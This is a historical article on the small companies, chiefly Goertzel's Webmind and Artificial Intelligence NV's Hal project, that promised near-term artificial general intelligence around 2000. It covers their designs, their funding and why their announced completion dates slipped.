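# Promises of near-term AGI by independent builders around 2000

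## Who the independent builders were and what they promised

Around 2000, a few small companies set out to build software with human-level general intelligence, a goal that most university researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) had long since put aside. Their founders thought the work would take a few years. In *The Webmind AI Engine* (April 2001), Ben Goertzel estimated that his team could complete the first version of a "real AI" within 18 to 24 months if someone funded it. Peter Voss projected three to six years for his own company in *Implications of Adaptive Artificial General Intelligence, for Legal Rights and Obligations* (2006), an article that grew out of a lecture he gave in December 2005.

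Goertzel had a doctorate in mathematics and had taught mathematics, computer science and psychology at universities in the United States, New Zealand and Australia. In 1997 he and a group of friends founded Webmind Inc., which had offices in New York and in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, according to the company's notice of its coming bankruptcy. At its peak, 50 scientists and engineers worked on the AI project. The company failed in the spring of 2001, and Goertzel then ran a second one, Novamente.

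Voss was an electronics engineer by training who came from business. He told InTechnology, a podcast from the chipmaker Intel, that his first software company started in a garage, grew to 400 people and listed on the stock market. He then left to study intelligence, for five years according to the podcast and ten according to Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, an interview with Voss about Adaptive AI, the company he founded afterwards. A third figure, Shane Legg, worked for Goertzel before co-founding the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010.

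Goertzel and Voss were independent builders: founders or small teams trying to build a general intelligence outside universities and large companies.

### General and narrow intelligence

The independent builders wanted to create what is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can learn and reason across many kinds of tasks at roughly human level. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for one kind of task. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel listed chess, medical diagnosis, car driving, algebra and theorem proving as typical narrow fields, and acknowledged that some programs did extremely well in them.

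Voss distinguished between the intelligence of a system's engineers and the intelligence of the system itself. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could not play checkers. According to Voss, its engineers had worked out how a computer might play good chess, and the machine carried out their solution. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) calls this external intelligence. A system with internal intelligence acquires new skills by itself. *Essentials of general intelligence*, an early chapter by Voss (2002), contains the same idea, defining general intelligence as the skills, tied to no particular subject, that a system needs to learn any subject.

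Most AI researchers assumed that solving the parts of intelligence one by one would eventually produce the whole, but Goertzel accepted this only in part. In his experience with the Webmind software, the best way to build one faculty on its own was often very different from the best way to build it inside a complete system. If he was right, decades of good narrow programs might leave a researcher not much closer to AGI, and a newcomer who started with the complete system would lose little by ignoring them.

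The name "artificial general intelligence" came later than the project. In April 2001 Goertzel was still writing "real AI", which was also the working title of a book of essays he was editing with Cassio Pennachin. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one in 2002 or so, and that Legg proposed "artificial general intelligence". Voss says that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the phrase together. Goertzel's version is more likely, since he disclaims credit he could easily have taken, but the difference matters little. The change of name shows in Voss's chapter of August 2002, which uses "AGI" throughout its opening but announces a forthcoming book called *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. Springer eventually published the collection as *Artificial General Intelligence*, in 2005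 according to Goertzel.

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the term before any of the three, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on future arms races. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in almost any industrial or military operation. Goertzel learned of the paper only some years after adopting the term.

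Goertzel avoided the existing term "strong AI", which the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil favoured, partly because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, which seemed needlessly rude. Philosophers also already used it for a claim about whether machines really have minds. He also liked that "AGI" echoed the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are meant to measure. He conceded that the new term had faults, since no real system is wholly general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is. Legg and a co-author had collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence.

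### Why outsiders took up the goal

Anyone who claimed that AGI was possible and so valuable had to explain why the thousands of professionals in the field were not building it. In 2001 Goertzel answered with an explanation from Voss. According to Voss, about 80% of people in AI did not want to work on general intelligence and preferred specialised pieces of it. Of those who did want to, 80% drifted to other topics because journals and grant bodies rewarded those instead. Of those who did work on it, 80% started from mistaken ideas. Nearly all of the rest lacked the money to carry out their ideas.

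Of a thousand AI researchers, the first filter leaves 200, the second 40, the third eight, and the fourth perhaps one or none. By this estimate, the long failure to build AGI is weak evidence that AGI is hard, because hardly anyone has properly tried. It would also mean that a team with the right ideas needs only funding, which both Webmind's former staff and Voss believed was true of themselves.

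The percentages are impressions, as the repeated 80 suggests. The first two filters are at least plausible. In 2006 Voss added a historical reason for them, saying that the field's founders had promised to solve the problem in five or ten years, and that their failure gave the subject such a bad name that few would work on it. The third filter is more doubtful because someone has to decide whose ideas are mistaken, and here that person was a competitor. Goertzel made such judgments in his review of earlier projects. He thought Cyc, which set out to encode all common-sense knowledge in formal logic, had given up the aim of an autonomous mind. Soar, a system from the psychologist Allen Newell's programme for a unified theory of cognition, had in his view shrunk to a tool for limited experiments. He thought Japan's Fifth Generation project, the one large attempt to put all the pieces together,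 had failed because it lacked a theory of mind, and that the field had drawn the wrong lesson from it. Each judgment may be correct, but a reader who counts these projects as serious attempts that fell short will think the problem much harder.

Voss was still making this argument more than twenty years later, when he and Jovanović suggested that AGI had not been built because no project had combined the right theory with adequate funding.

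The builders believed that although the filters had kept anyone from succeeding so far, better hardware meant someone might succeed now. *Webmind's Digital Environment*, an unpublished manuscript by Ben Goertzel and his father Ted, a sociologist, traces how this belief formed. It describes a search for suitable hardware that began with biological computers, which turned out to be at least a couple of decades away. Next came a Cray supercomputer at the University of Nevada, whose processors all had to perform the same operation at the same moment, which suited mathematics better than building a mind. A Connection Machine, which Ben Goertzel could use while working in Australia, let each processor do its own work, but it was awkward to program and not much faster than a network of good workstations. Personal computers were improving so quickly that by the mid-1990s networks of them, which a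 small company could afford, were overtaking machines that cost millions.

By 2001 Goertzel judged the available hardware "barely adequate" for a complete AI system and expected it to keep improving. Voss similarly recalls in the podcast *The Path to General Artificial Intelligence* that the contributors to the book felt hardware and software had advanced far enough to return to the original problem.

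Even with adequate hardware, a builder has to know what to run on it. Goertzel took seriously the objection that the only ways to make a thinking machine might be to copy the human brain closely or to simulate something like its evolution. Neuroscience was not yet advanced enough for the first, and no computer of the day was powerful enough for the second. He believed that his team had found another way by working out an architecture from psychology, neurophysiology, mathematics and philosophy together. Anyone who shared that belief would see a finished design, barely sufficient machines and a large programming job that would take years. Otherwise, the date depended on discoveries that nobody could schedule.

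*Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), an essay written a week after Webmind closed, describes how the internet boom paid for the attempt. An article in *The Wall Street Journal* brought in money from wealthy readers when professional investors were holding back. A partner in the first venture capital firm to back the company recommended it to others as a "cocktail party investment". If it worked they would be rich, and if it failed they could talk about having been in on an interesting swindle. In early 1999 the founders were persuading venture capitalists to invest less than they offered. Goertzel thought that only a few of the early investors understood the software or the difficulty of the task, and that most were betting on clever people in a rising market. Their investment is therefore poor evidence that the timetable was credible, but it let the founders hire a staff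 for a project that a university department would have struggled to support.

### What the rest of the field expected

Academics who gave a date for human-level machines put them decades away. In October 2000 Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, a major center of AI research, held a one-day conference on computing and the world of 2050. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, most of the panel expected computers to equal or surpass human reasoning within about 50 years. Kurzweil's date was 2030. He too relied on the rapid improvement of computers, but he also expected much from brain scanning and reverse engineering the mind, which Goertzel hoped to do without.

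These dates came from the optimists. David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, held that no machine would think until it could reproduce the whole range of mental life, including dreams and emotions. Raj Reddy, who founded Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, doubted that society would spend the billions of dollars needed to make robots more capable than people. The independent builders were asking for a tiny fraction of that. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field and a speaker that day, had made an embarrassing prediction in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985.

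Legg's experience supports this. In a 2023 profile, TIME reports that he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%, and that most AI researchers long dismissed the idea. By Legg's account, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent, thought the prediction "pretty crazy" until they changed their minds in 2023. He dates the forecast to more than two decades before the profile, though the interview that TIME cites for it is from 2011. If his memory is right, Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's, expected to wait a quarter of a century around the time Goertzel expected to wait two years, and respected academics found even the longer wait absurdly short.

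### Kinds of promise

Goertzel's and Legg's figures measure different things. A completion estimate is how much time or money a builder says their own design needs before it works. An arrival forecast is a prediction of when anyone, using any method, will build AGI. Voss gave both in the same passage in 2006, estimating three to six years for his own company and forecasting AGI in less than ten. If another team had succeeded in 2012 by an unrelated method, his forecast would have come true even though his own company had missed its estimate.

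A conditional promise is an estimate that holds only if something else happens first, usually the arrival of funding. After Webmind closed, Goertzel and some of his colleagues sought donations as the Real AI Institute. They believed they could launch a "baby" digital mind by the end of March 2002, and they hoped to raise $500,000 by the end of August 2001 to cover a year's living expenses for a core team. If the money never comes, a missed date doesn't show whether the estimate was right, and a builder who stays short of money can repeat the promise for years without testing it.

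People can also estimate when their project will finish by adding up the steps left in their plan (the inside view) or by looking at how long similar projects took (the outside view). The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to finish sooner than similar projects have.

Both methods run into trouble when the problem is unformulated, meaning that people haven't agreed on what a solution must contain and so can't list the tasks in advance. Beating the world chess champion is a formulated problem because the rules determine who has won, but building AGI was unformulated even inside Webmind. Goertzel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment. Pei Wang, the company's director of research, defined it roughly as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Goertzel considered the two definitions close, but neither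 supplied a test. The company had no IQ test for its software, and he thought nobody could begin to devise one until many intelligent programs of the same type existed.

The team had six goals for version 1.0, including conversing in simple English, learning its users' preferences, and predicting economic and financial data from numbers and news. Goertzel thought a program that met these goals would deserve to be called intelligent, but he wrote that this was "ultimately" a "subjective decision". The schedule of 18 to 24 months was for implementing a particular design and reaching goals its designers had chosen, so a sceptic could accept the schedule and still doubt that the result would be a mind.

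Researchers still disagreed about AGI after the field had a name. Wang's overview page, *Artificial General Intelligence*, records that the 40 or so researchers at a first workshop in 2006 had no consensus on what AGI was or how to achieve it. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), an IBM guide updated in July 2026, still reports no consensus and lists eight families of definition, ranging from passing for human in conversation to doing economically valuable work. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) described several new attempts to measure AGI more rigorously, one of which divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains borrowed from human psychology.

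## 1997 to April 2001: Webmind and its moving completion date

Webmind Inc. started in 1997 as Intelligenesis Corporation and later took the name of its software. *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* gives the fullest account of the software's development. Goertzel wrote it while still looking for money to continue, which gave him a reason to describe the work as nearly done, though he was also frank about his mistakes. Little outside evidence exists because, according to a later résumé of Goertzel's, the company treated most of its research as proprietary.

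### A mind made of interacting agents

Goertzel had worked for about ten years on the theory he brought to the company. He called it the psynet model, from "psy" for mind and "net" for network. He explained it to general readers in *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an undated article in which he treats 1996 as the present.

In this theory a mind is a population of small programs, which he called magicians because each can transform, create or destroy others. Most look for patterns in the rest of the population. When one finds a pattern, the pattern becomes a new magician, and others can look for patterns in it.

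Such a population would become random noise if nothing in it lasted, but Goertzel argued that some groups of magicians keep re-creating each other. If A keeps changing B into A while B keeps changing A into B, the pair survives even though neither member lasts long. He thought that memories, perceptions and the self were all stable groups like this. In an intelligent system, he expected these groups to form a "dual network", in which the same parts belong to both a hierarchy and a web of associations between related items. In the hierarchy, simple patterns build up into complex ones, as when the visual cortex assembles lines into shapes and shapes into scenes. He held that this dual structure was necessary and sufficient for a mind.

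The first WebMind design applied the theory to the World Wide Web. Each magician would be a web page or a pattern among pages. A new page would move around the network until it reached related magicians. Activation would then spread from it along its links, prompting the most active magicians to search for new links. Goertzel counted the arrival of a page as perception, a message to another system as action, and the movement and spreading activation as thought.

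The Web would also provide the computing power. Goertzel argued that a purpose-built supercomputer would be out of date before it ran. If a team began wiring together 100,000 of the best chips in 1996 and finished in 1999, and chips doubled in speed every 18 months, the machine would match only 25,000 of the newest ones. A network could add better machines as they appeared.

Goertzel admitted that no experiment had specifically confirmed the psynet model, but he thought a Web mind was achievable with the technology of the day, and he promised readers a prototype on his website in mid-1997. In 2001 he described the starting point more modestly, saying he had learned from the theory how not to build a thinking machine and which general direction to take. He had tried for years to turn it into rigorous mathematics and failed. An earlier prototype, written in 1994 in the programming language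 Haskell, had done little except use up the computer's memory.

### The first Java version

Goertzel began coding the new system in April 1997, after moving back to the United States. In September his college friend Ken Silverman took over most of the programming. A prototype in mid-1997 would therefore have come two or three months after coding began.

He chose Java, then a new language, because the same program could run on almost any computer and easily exchange messages with copies of itself on other machines. Goertzel and Goertzel write that in the system the team built with it, the magicians became "nodes", of which there were several dozen types. Each node held some data, procedures for working on the data, and links to the other nodes it could act on. Goertzel's company white paper, *WebMind*, also describes a third kind of component, mobile agents that travelled through the network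 looking for relationships worth recording as new links.

The Goertzels acknowledged that Java had drawbacks. It cleared unused memory automatically, which prevented many bugs but slowed programs. It also did not switch between many simultaneous tasks as well as they wanted, which mattered for a program that might contain hundreds of millions of objects on machines with four processors each.

The company also needed an income. The family of co-founder Lisa Pazer had provided seed money in early 1998, but it would last only about three months. Pazer had been a market analyst on Wall Street, where one group of colleagues studied charts and another read the news, and she asked whether Webmind could combine the two. Goertzel told her that this was easy compared with human-level conversation. The early version found correlations between news trends and market movements.

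Building a real program also revealed two tasks that had not been apparent from the theory. Making the system run well across many machines was a very big job in itself, and the team concluded that a really smart system would need billions of agents, not the small assemblage it had planned. Goertzel noticed that the work was taking longer than he had projected. He had written prototypes before but had no experience with large-scale software engineering.

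### Modules and a rewrite

In 1999 the team shifted its focus from the framework that connected the agents to the agents themselves. Goertzel's staff began dividing Webmind into specialised modules, much as a human brain is born with specialised wiring for functions such as language and vision. The modules covered reasoning, language, evolutionary learning, and what the staff called the psyche, meaning feelings, goals and motivations. This made Webmind an integrative design, one that combines several methods in a single system.

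Much of Webmind's reasoning component came from Pei Wang, who arrived with his own half-finished AI system, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). Wang designed NARS around his definition of intelligence, which required it to draw tentative conclusions that it could later withdraw. The evolutionary module imitated natural selection to produce new concepts and agents. Jeff Pressing, a psychology professor who had traded on the Australian markets, contributed methods for analysing numbers.

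The modules were supposed to feed each other. Agents resembling neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on brain cells, found rough associations that the reasoning module used to select what to reason about. Evolution produced new concepts, and the reasoning module evaluated them. This addressed a serious problem, since a reasoning program can draw a vast number of conclusions and needs a way to choose among them. As the modules began to work together, the team believed they were very close to real intelligence, and even the business staff got excited.

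Intelligenesis made its most definite public promise on 22 April 1999, when it announced that the first release of Webmind version 1.0 would come at the end of that year (Intelligenesis, 1999). In the same press release, it named Andy Siciliano, a former head of fixed income and treasuries at Swiss Bank Corporation, as its new chief executive.

Later in 1999 the agents grew more complex and began to overload the code underneath them. After much argument, Goertzel decided to rewrite the core of the system from scratch. He gave the job to the Brazilian office under Cassio Pennachin, who had joined in 1998 as a 21-year-old student after answering an online advertisement and offering to work for a month without pay. Pennachin's group grew to 60 people, and the whole company to 130. The group worked on the rewrite in the autumn of 1999 and early 2000, and was partway through it when the date for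 version 1.0 arrived.

Goertzel thought the new version was much better engineered and that the overall design was now right. He also accepted that getting the machine to work could well take several years, which he later thought should have been obvious from the beginning.

### Baby Webmind

Language was the next obstacle. The team had tried to have Webmind learn it by extracting patterns from texts, but this did not work well. They then turned to databases in which linguists had written out the rules of language. These helped for some purposes, but Goertzel considered built-in rules acceptable only if the system could revise them through its own learning.

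Karin Verspoor, who directed the language work, explained the difficulty to a New Jersey newspaper in June 2000. A child who sees a green cup and repeatedly hears the word "cup" eventually works out that a cup does not have to be green. Programmers could tell a computer that a cup differs from a glass, but *Artificial IQ* (Sherwood, 2000) reported Verspoor's view that it was hard to identify all the important relationships and took enormous effort to encode them by hand. Without tools for learning by itself, the system would eventually reach a dead end.

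The team concluded that the mind it had designed could think but could not mature. Its solution was "experiential interactive learning", in which a "Baby Webmind" would share a simple simulated world of files, directories and financial data series with its human teachers. If someone mentioned moving to a new house, the program would relate the phrase to its own experience of moving files between directories. It would understand eating by analogy with taking in a text and breaking it into parts.

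An essay by the German journalist Frank Schirrmacher describes Goertzel making this case to Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief research strategist, in a 15-minute meeting at a New York hotel. Myhrvold asked whether the system knew what it was. Goertzel answered that it was still a baby, and that its teachers would talk to it about files and shapes, not trees and flowers, which it would never know.

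A program that learns by doing has to be able to act, and the team had neglected action until then. The team developed "schemas", small programs for actions, which Webmind was supposed to learn by combining evolution and reasoning.

During 2000 the team stopped thinking of new kinds of agents to add, and Goertzel took this as a sign that the design was complete. He checked this by going through a textbook of psychology or cognitive science and explaining how Webmind accounted for each aspect of the mind in it. A design can pass this check without working, because passing shows only that every topic has a component assigned to it. By the end of the year the team had written nearly all of the code, and Goertzel believed that the engineering was basically over and the teaching could start. But in April 2001 Baby Webmind still could not ground its language in experience, and he hoped to have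 that working "maybe in a few months".

### The state of the engine in 2001

At the start of 2001 the team completed version 0.5 of what it now called the Webmind AI Engine. For the first time all the modules ran together across many machines, with millions of nodes and billions of links. The system had more than 750,000 lines of Java. Goertzel wrote that only "two small problems" remained.

One difficulty was that hundreds of numerical settings controlled the system's behaviour. Some determined how speculative its reasoning was, and others affected the kinds of associations it made, how its simulated evolution proceeded or the traffic between machines. The settings affected each other, so the engineers could not find the best value for each one separately. Even a system with only 100 settings and two possible values for each would have about 10³⁰ combinations. Engineers test only a small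 fraction of the combinations, but they still need many experiments to learn which changes help.

The other problem was speed, because the engine ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously. At 300 times too slow, a one-minute exchange would take five hours. Goertzel pointed out that the slowness also made the tuning worse, because the team could not run enough experiments to find good settings.

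The team briefly feared it would have to rebuild everything again. Then a Brazilian engineer rewrote the most critical parts of the thinking process in about 5,000 lines of C, which runs faster than Java. Goertzel expected such changes to speed up the system by several orders of magnitude, and said experiments supported this. He kept most of the Java for supporting work such as communication between machines.

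The compact new core is the best evidence for his optimism. After four years, the team knew which small part of a huge program did the thinking, and a thousandfold speedup would have solved the speed problem. But the engineer had only just finished the core, and faster code would not show how to choose the settings or that Webmind would learn when taught. It was also the team's third version of the core, after the original Java version and the Brazilian rewrite.

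Goertzel called the result a "¾ finished thinking machine". This may be a fair or even modest description of the code, since nearly every planned component existed. But to estimate how much of the problem it had solved, the team needed to know everything that was left. In 1998 it had not expected the trouble with distribution or the need for billions of agents. In 1999 it did not foresee the rewrite, and it turned to learning by experience only after its approach to language had failed. The team had not begun teaching the system, although the system's intelligence was supposed to depend on it.

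### The announced dates

Webmind's first public date was mid-1997, for the promised prototype. Rogers, a trade journalist, reported the next one, writing that the company expected Webmind to be ready for commercial use by the end of January. The report is undated but was written after the company's founding in early 1997, and the context suggests that the month was most likely January 1998 or 1999. Webmind Inc. gave the last date when it announced its coming bankruptcy, saying that the AI Engine was scheduled for completion in mid-2002.

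| Document | Date of document | Promise | Date promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, article on Web intelligence | Undated, about 1996 | Public prototype | Mid-1997 |
| Rogers, trade report | Undated, probably late 1997 or late 1998 | Webmind ready for commercial use | End of January |
| Intelligenesis, press release | 22 April 1999 | First release of version 1.0 | End of 1999 |
| Webmind Inc., bankruptcy notice | Early April 2001 | Completed AI Engine | Mid-2002 |

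The four dates refer to different things. A prototype on a website can be very crude, and a product that helps traders read the news can be ready for sale long before it can think. The 1999 press release presents version 1.0 as a system that understands the meaning of concepts in text and speech. It does not mention human-level intelligence, which the AI Engine was intended to display when complete, according to the 2001 notice.

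With that caution, the last two dates can be compared. In April 1999 the company expected to release version 1.0 in about eight months. In April 2001 it had version 0.5, and its schedule had about 15 months to run. The expected finish was further away after two years of work, during which the staff had grown from just over 50 to a peak of 130. A schedule can lengthen when a team learns what a task involves, so the later date may have been the better estimate. But both estimates rested on a feeling that the design was settled and mostly needed engineering.

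The documents also differed on what a completed Webmind would be able to do. Someone who read only the bankruptcy notice would have expected a human-level machine in mid-2002. In his technical article of April 2001, Goertzel expected the first version to be "significantly stupider than humans overall", though better in many particular fields. He allowed 18 to 24 months for that version, starting only when new funding arrived, and thought a version that could compete with people overall might follow within a couple of years.

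### What the company sold

Webmind did release working software. Its best-tested product was the Market Predictor, which predicted the daily prices of currencies and stock indices from news and numbers. In the company's white paper, Goertzel compared predictions of whether a market would rise or fall, made with and without information from news texts:

| Market | Share correct with news | Share correct without news | Gain in percentage points |
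|---|---|---|---|
| Eurodollar futures | 81.3% | 53.5% | 27.8 |
| Dow Jones | 90.0% | 63.5% | 26.5 |
| Yen futures | 83.3% | 59.0% | 24.3 |
| Cocoa futures | 82.5% | 60.9% | 21.6 |
| US Treasury bond futures | 68.2% | 53.7% | 14.5 |

Over a year of simulated trading, news text raised the profit on Treasury bond futures from 7.8% to 95.8%, and on cocoa from 19.9% to 30.6%. These results are extraordinarily good for daily market prediction, but they are weak evidence that the method would make money in real trading. Rogers described the models in the company's early tests as "optimized", and a model adjusted to fit past prices can do far better on those prices than on later ones.

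Goertzel found it almost impossible to convince anyone that a market prediction system worked, because investors had met so many frauds and so many clever people who had fooled themselves. Even with Siciliano's reputation and contacts, the company got only a small hedge fund started. In the bankruptcy notice, Webmind Inc. reported that the predictor had made a healthy profit during the recent turmoil but gave no figure.

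By early 1999 the company was looking for a product that would be easier to sell than market predictions and easier to finish than a thinking machine. It first tried to use the Market Predictor to pick out the best messages on financial discussion boards. This worked badly because messages that might help to predict a share price, such as a hundred insulting Microsoft, could still be tedious to read. The team then built software specifically for sorting messages, which became the Webmind Classification System, a general tool for sorting documents into categories. NetCurrents, which monitored online discussion, signed up on 7 June 2000 and used the software to show whether messages about a company were mostly optimistic or pessimistic. Sherwood called NetCurrents the first commercial partner.

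Webmind also offered a search product and a Recommendation System, which let shoppers make vague requests such as a fairly cheap computer with a very big monitor. These products were narrow AI, only loosely connected to the thinking machine. The Market Predictor and the Classification System reused pieces of the AI Engine's code but did not run on the engine, which Goertzel thought was too slow and needed too much hardware for most products. The team got around this with what it called rule exportation. The engine worked out relationships between words and concepts in a set of documents and exported them as a kind of elaborate thesaurus, which the lighter products used to index documents.

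Rule exportation shows that the engine could do something useful. But a good thesaurus falls far short of a program that holds conversations and learns from experience. A customer who was pleased with the Classification System had learned almost nothing about whether Webmind would ever think.

### Why the company failed

Goertzel put the total raised from private investors between 1998 and 2001 at roughly $21 million. Webmind must have spent nearly all of that, since it ended with large debts and small revenues. In the summer of 2000 it agreed a deal with an overseas media company, which would invest several million dollars, use the software and help sell it. Negotiations over details lasted eight months. During that time technology shares collapsed, and many of the internet companies that might have bought Webmind's products began laying off staff. The media company withdrew when the two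 sides were already arranging the bank transfer.

In its notice, the company attributed the bankruptcy to this withdrawal. According to Goertzel, Webmind also lost a major part of another investment round, put together by Siciliano's contacts, when news broke of a minor scandal involving one of the investors. The company had already hired experienced salespeople. Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. Many of the Brazilian programmers had known little of the danger and were still coding when they learned by email that it was their last day.

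Goertzel gave several explanations for the failure, starting with bad luck. He wrote that the company would still be alive if its main backer had not withdrawn. This is probably true for the following few months, though he admitted that the money would not have guaranteed long-term success. Bad luck is a much better explanation for Webmind's closure in April 2001 than for the lack of a thinking machine by then. At the company's average funding of about $7 million a year, continuing for the 15 months to mid-2002 would have cost almost $9 million, with little income from products, and the engine would have had to meet its schedule for the first time.

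He also blamed marketing. By his account the Classification System was 98% accurate, compared with 40% to 60% for competing products, but it still sold poorly. The company took too long to realise that customers would pay for help in using the software, and meanwhile its scientists spent weeks or months on each customer's data without charging for it. Better sales could have kept the research going. Goertzel cited Cyc, the project to encode common-sense knowledge, which had survived since 1984 with, in his opinion, little to show for it. Cyc also shows that a project can be funded for many years without reaching general intelligence.

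Goertzel's third explanation was that Webmind needed about five years of guaranteed funding, as makers of new computer chips sometimes get. Five years from 1998 would have covered the mid-2002 date, and the team would not have had to keep stopping to build products. But he noted that a chip company can begin with a well-understood overall design. Webmind's design was still changing in 2000, when the team added learning by experience and a way to learn actions. The founders also did not see the need for such funding in 1999, when they tried to take less money than their investors offered because they expected revenue soon.

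Goertzel's most persuasive explanation was that creative research cannot be run like a business. He said his team had gone partway into many dead ends and backed out, and that nothing could have sped this up much, because only the research itself could show which paths were dead ends. The history of the engine supports him, but the same reasoning undermines his completion dates. A team that cannot tell in advance which paths will fail cannot know that it is three quarters of the way to the end, so Goertzel's team had no firmer basis for promising mid-2002 than for promising the end of 1999.

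### The unfinished rocket

After the closure, Goertzel noticed that his colleagues disagreed about the AI Engine. Some who had not worked closely on it resented the time and money spent on it, while those who had built it thought it ridiculous to stop so close to finishing. He turned the disagreement into a dialogue about 45 engineers building the world's first rocket. They have built all the components, rebuilt some, and fitted them together, but the money runs out before they can add the nosecone and rework part of the ignition system so that it does not explode.

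The engineers plead that only the nosecone is missing. The investors ask, "And then what?" and predict, "Then you'll have to rebuild something else." The engineers reply that maybe they will, but not much. When the investors point out that the rocket doesn't fly, the engineers answer that of course it doesn't, because it isn't finished.

Goertzel sided with the engineers in his rocket analogy, but he gave the investors a good argument. The engineers count the jobs left on their list. The investors do not understand rockets, but they have noticed that finishing one job has always led to another. The same had been true of Webmind since 1997, and someone who knew nothing about artificial intelligence could have seen it.

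The engineers would reply that outsiders cannot tell whether a project's builders keep finding new problems because they are lost or because they are making progress. Each of Webmind's problems did arise from a more complete system than the one before, and nobody could have discovered that the modules ran too slowly together until they ran together. An investor who stopped every project that had needed rebuilding would also stop new projects that were making progress.

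The comparison with a rocket nevertheless favours the builders. Rocket engineers can use physics to calculate how much thrust they need and can test an engine on the ground, and everyone will agree on whether the rocket has flown. Goertzel had no accepted theory from which to calculate how fast or how large Webmind had to be before it could think, and no agreed test of whether it did. The comparison also treats an exploding ignition as a detail, but its counterparts in Webmind were the speed and the settings, which the team had to fix before it could begin the teaching that would show whether the design worked.

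Not all the insiders agreed that Webmind was nearly finished. Two of the technical staff left to build their own thinking machines because they found Webmind too complicated. One, who was going home to Bulgaria to work alone in his apartment, said it would take him three months. The other planned to work while wandering around Europe and expected to need years.

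## Other small ventures around 2000

The three-month plan had the shortest completion estimate of the period and the least support. The only surviving record of it is Goertzel's essay on Webmind's closure, in which Goertzel joked that the man might also finish a mathematical proof of the existence of God in his spare time. Webmind's failure to finish had apparently not convinced the man that the problem was hard. No result of his work is known.

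Other builders of the time were just as confident, but few promised human-level intelligence within a few years. An Israeli company set itself a ten-year deadline to achieve it. Hugo de Garis, who was building an artificial brain in Japan, mostly made promises about how many artificial neurons it would have and about a robot kitten.

| Builder | Date of promise | Promise | Date promised |
|---|---|---|---|
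| Former Webmind employee | April 2001 | A thinking machine | About July 2001 |
| Artificial Intelligence NV, Israel | 2001 | A program that passes for human in conversation | About 2011 |
| Hugo de Garis | By December 1997 | A brain of a billion artificial neurons | 2001 |
| Hugo de Garis | January 2000 | A brain of 10 billion neurons, near the bottom of the human range | About 2007 |
| Hugo de Garis and Michael Korkin | About 2000 | A robot kitten controlled by 75 million neurons | About 2002 |

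In his technical article of April 2001, Goertzel wrote that Cog, a robot project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, might succeed, but only after decades. Its researchers planned to achieve animal-like perception and movement before attempting thought. Goertzel also saw no evidence that anyone outside his own team had a serious and comprehensive design for a digital mind. He was looking for investors when he wrote this, but his criticisms of particular rivals were specific enough to check.

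### A child machine in Israel

Artificial Intelligence NV, also called Artificial Intelligence Enterprises or Ai, operated in Savion, near Tel Aviv. Jack Dunietz, an entrepreneur who had already founded several publicly traded companies, headed it. Jason Hutchens, a former colleague of Goertzel's at the University of Western Australia, ran the engineering, and the neurolinguist Anat Treister-Goren ran the training. The company occupied one of the largest mansions in Israel, which it called a "digital day care" on a web page copied in *Ai Research* (2004).

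Ai wanted to pass the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A machine passes if a person questioning it by text cannot reliably tell it from a human. Turing also suggested that programmers write something like a child's mind and then educate it, instead of trying to write an adult mind directly. In *Creating AI*, a 2001 workshop paper, Treister-Goren and Hutchens said that to their knowledge nobody had seriously pursued this suggestion before. They described a "decade-long" project with "complete financial backing". In another version of the paper, they wrote, "we believe that our technology will be the first to pass the Turing Test".

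The financial backing makes this promise easier to judge than Goertzel's conditional ones, because a missed date would be hard to blame on a lack of money.

Its program, Hal, started with only the letters of the alphabet and a preference for reward over punishment, according to the Reuters story *Hal! When will you grow up?* (Goldin, 2001). The program had two main parts, both statistical. One learned which characters tend to follow others and used this to predict the next one. The other learned which of Hal's outputs had earned rewards. Hal combined the two to choose a reply that was likely as language and likely to please its trainer.

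The trainer rewarded and punished Hal by editing its replies. She kept the good part of a reply, deleted the rest, and could type a better ending. Hal treated the characters she kept as rewarded, and the start of the deletion as the place where it had gone wrong.

Hal also extended its own alphabet. When two symbols often occurred together, it could join them into a new symbol, and by repeating this it built words without being told that words existed. It could also put two symbols into a class and apply what it had learned about a common one to a rare one. Since every new symbol had exactly two parts, Hal could easily split it again if it proved to be a mistake. Treister-Goren and Hutchens reported that Hal learned about half a dozen words from a single page of dialogue.

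Ai's plan, unlike Webmind's, gave the company a way to measure progress. Researchers on child language had already described how vocabulary, sentence length and other abilities grow with age. The trainers aimed for the next age level and told the programmers where Hal fell short. They reported that the first version of Hal conversed like a 15-month-old, using about ten words and responding to about 60 of its trainer's, and that the second conversed like an 18-month-old. In one exchange about packing for the park, the trainer mentioned bananas and Hal replied that monkeys eat bananas, repeating a phrase from an earlier conversation about the zoo.

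These results are weaker than they sound. Treister-Goren and Hutchens wrote that Hal had passed the Turing test at the level of a 15-month-old. Company publicity copied in *Re: Turing Test question* described an "Infant Turing Test" in which a user could not tell whether they were interacting with a human. But in the test the paper describes, a psycholinguist read a transcript of Hal talking with its trainer. She asked no questions and did not have to choose between Hal and a real child. The paper calls her "unsuspecting", but it also says she knew Hal was a program when she explained some of its errors.

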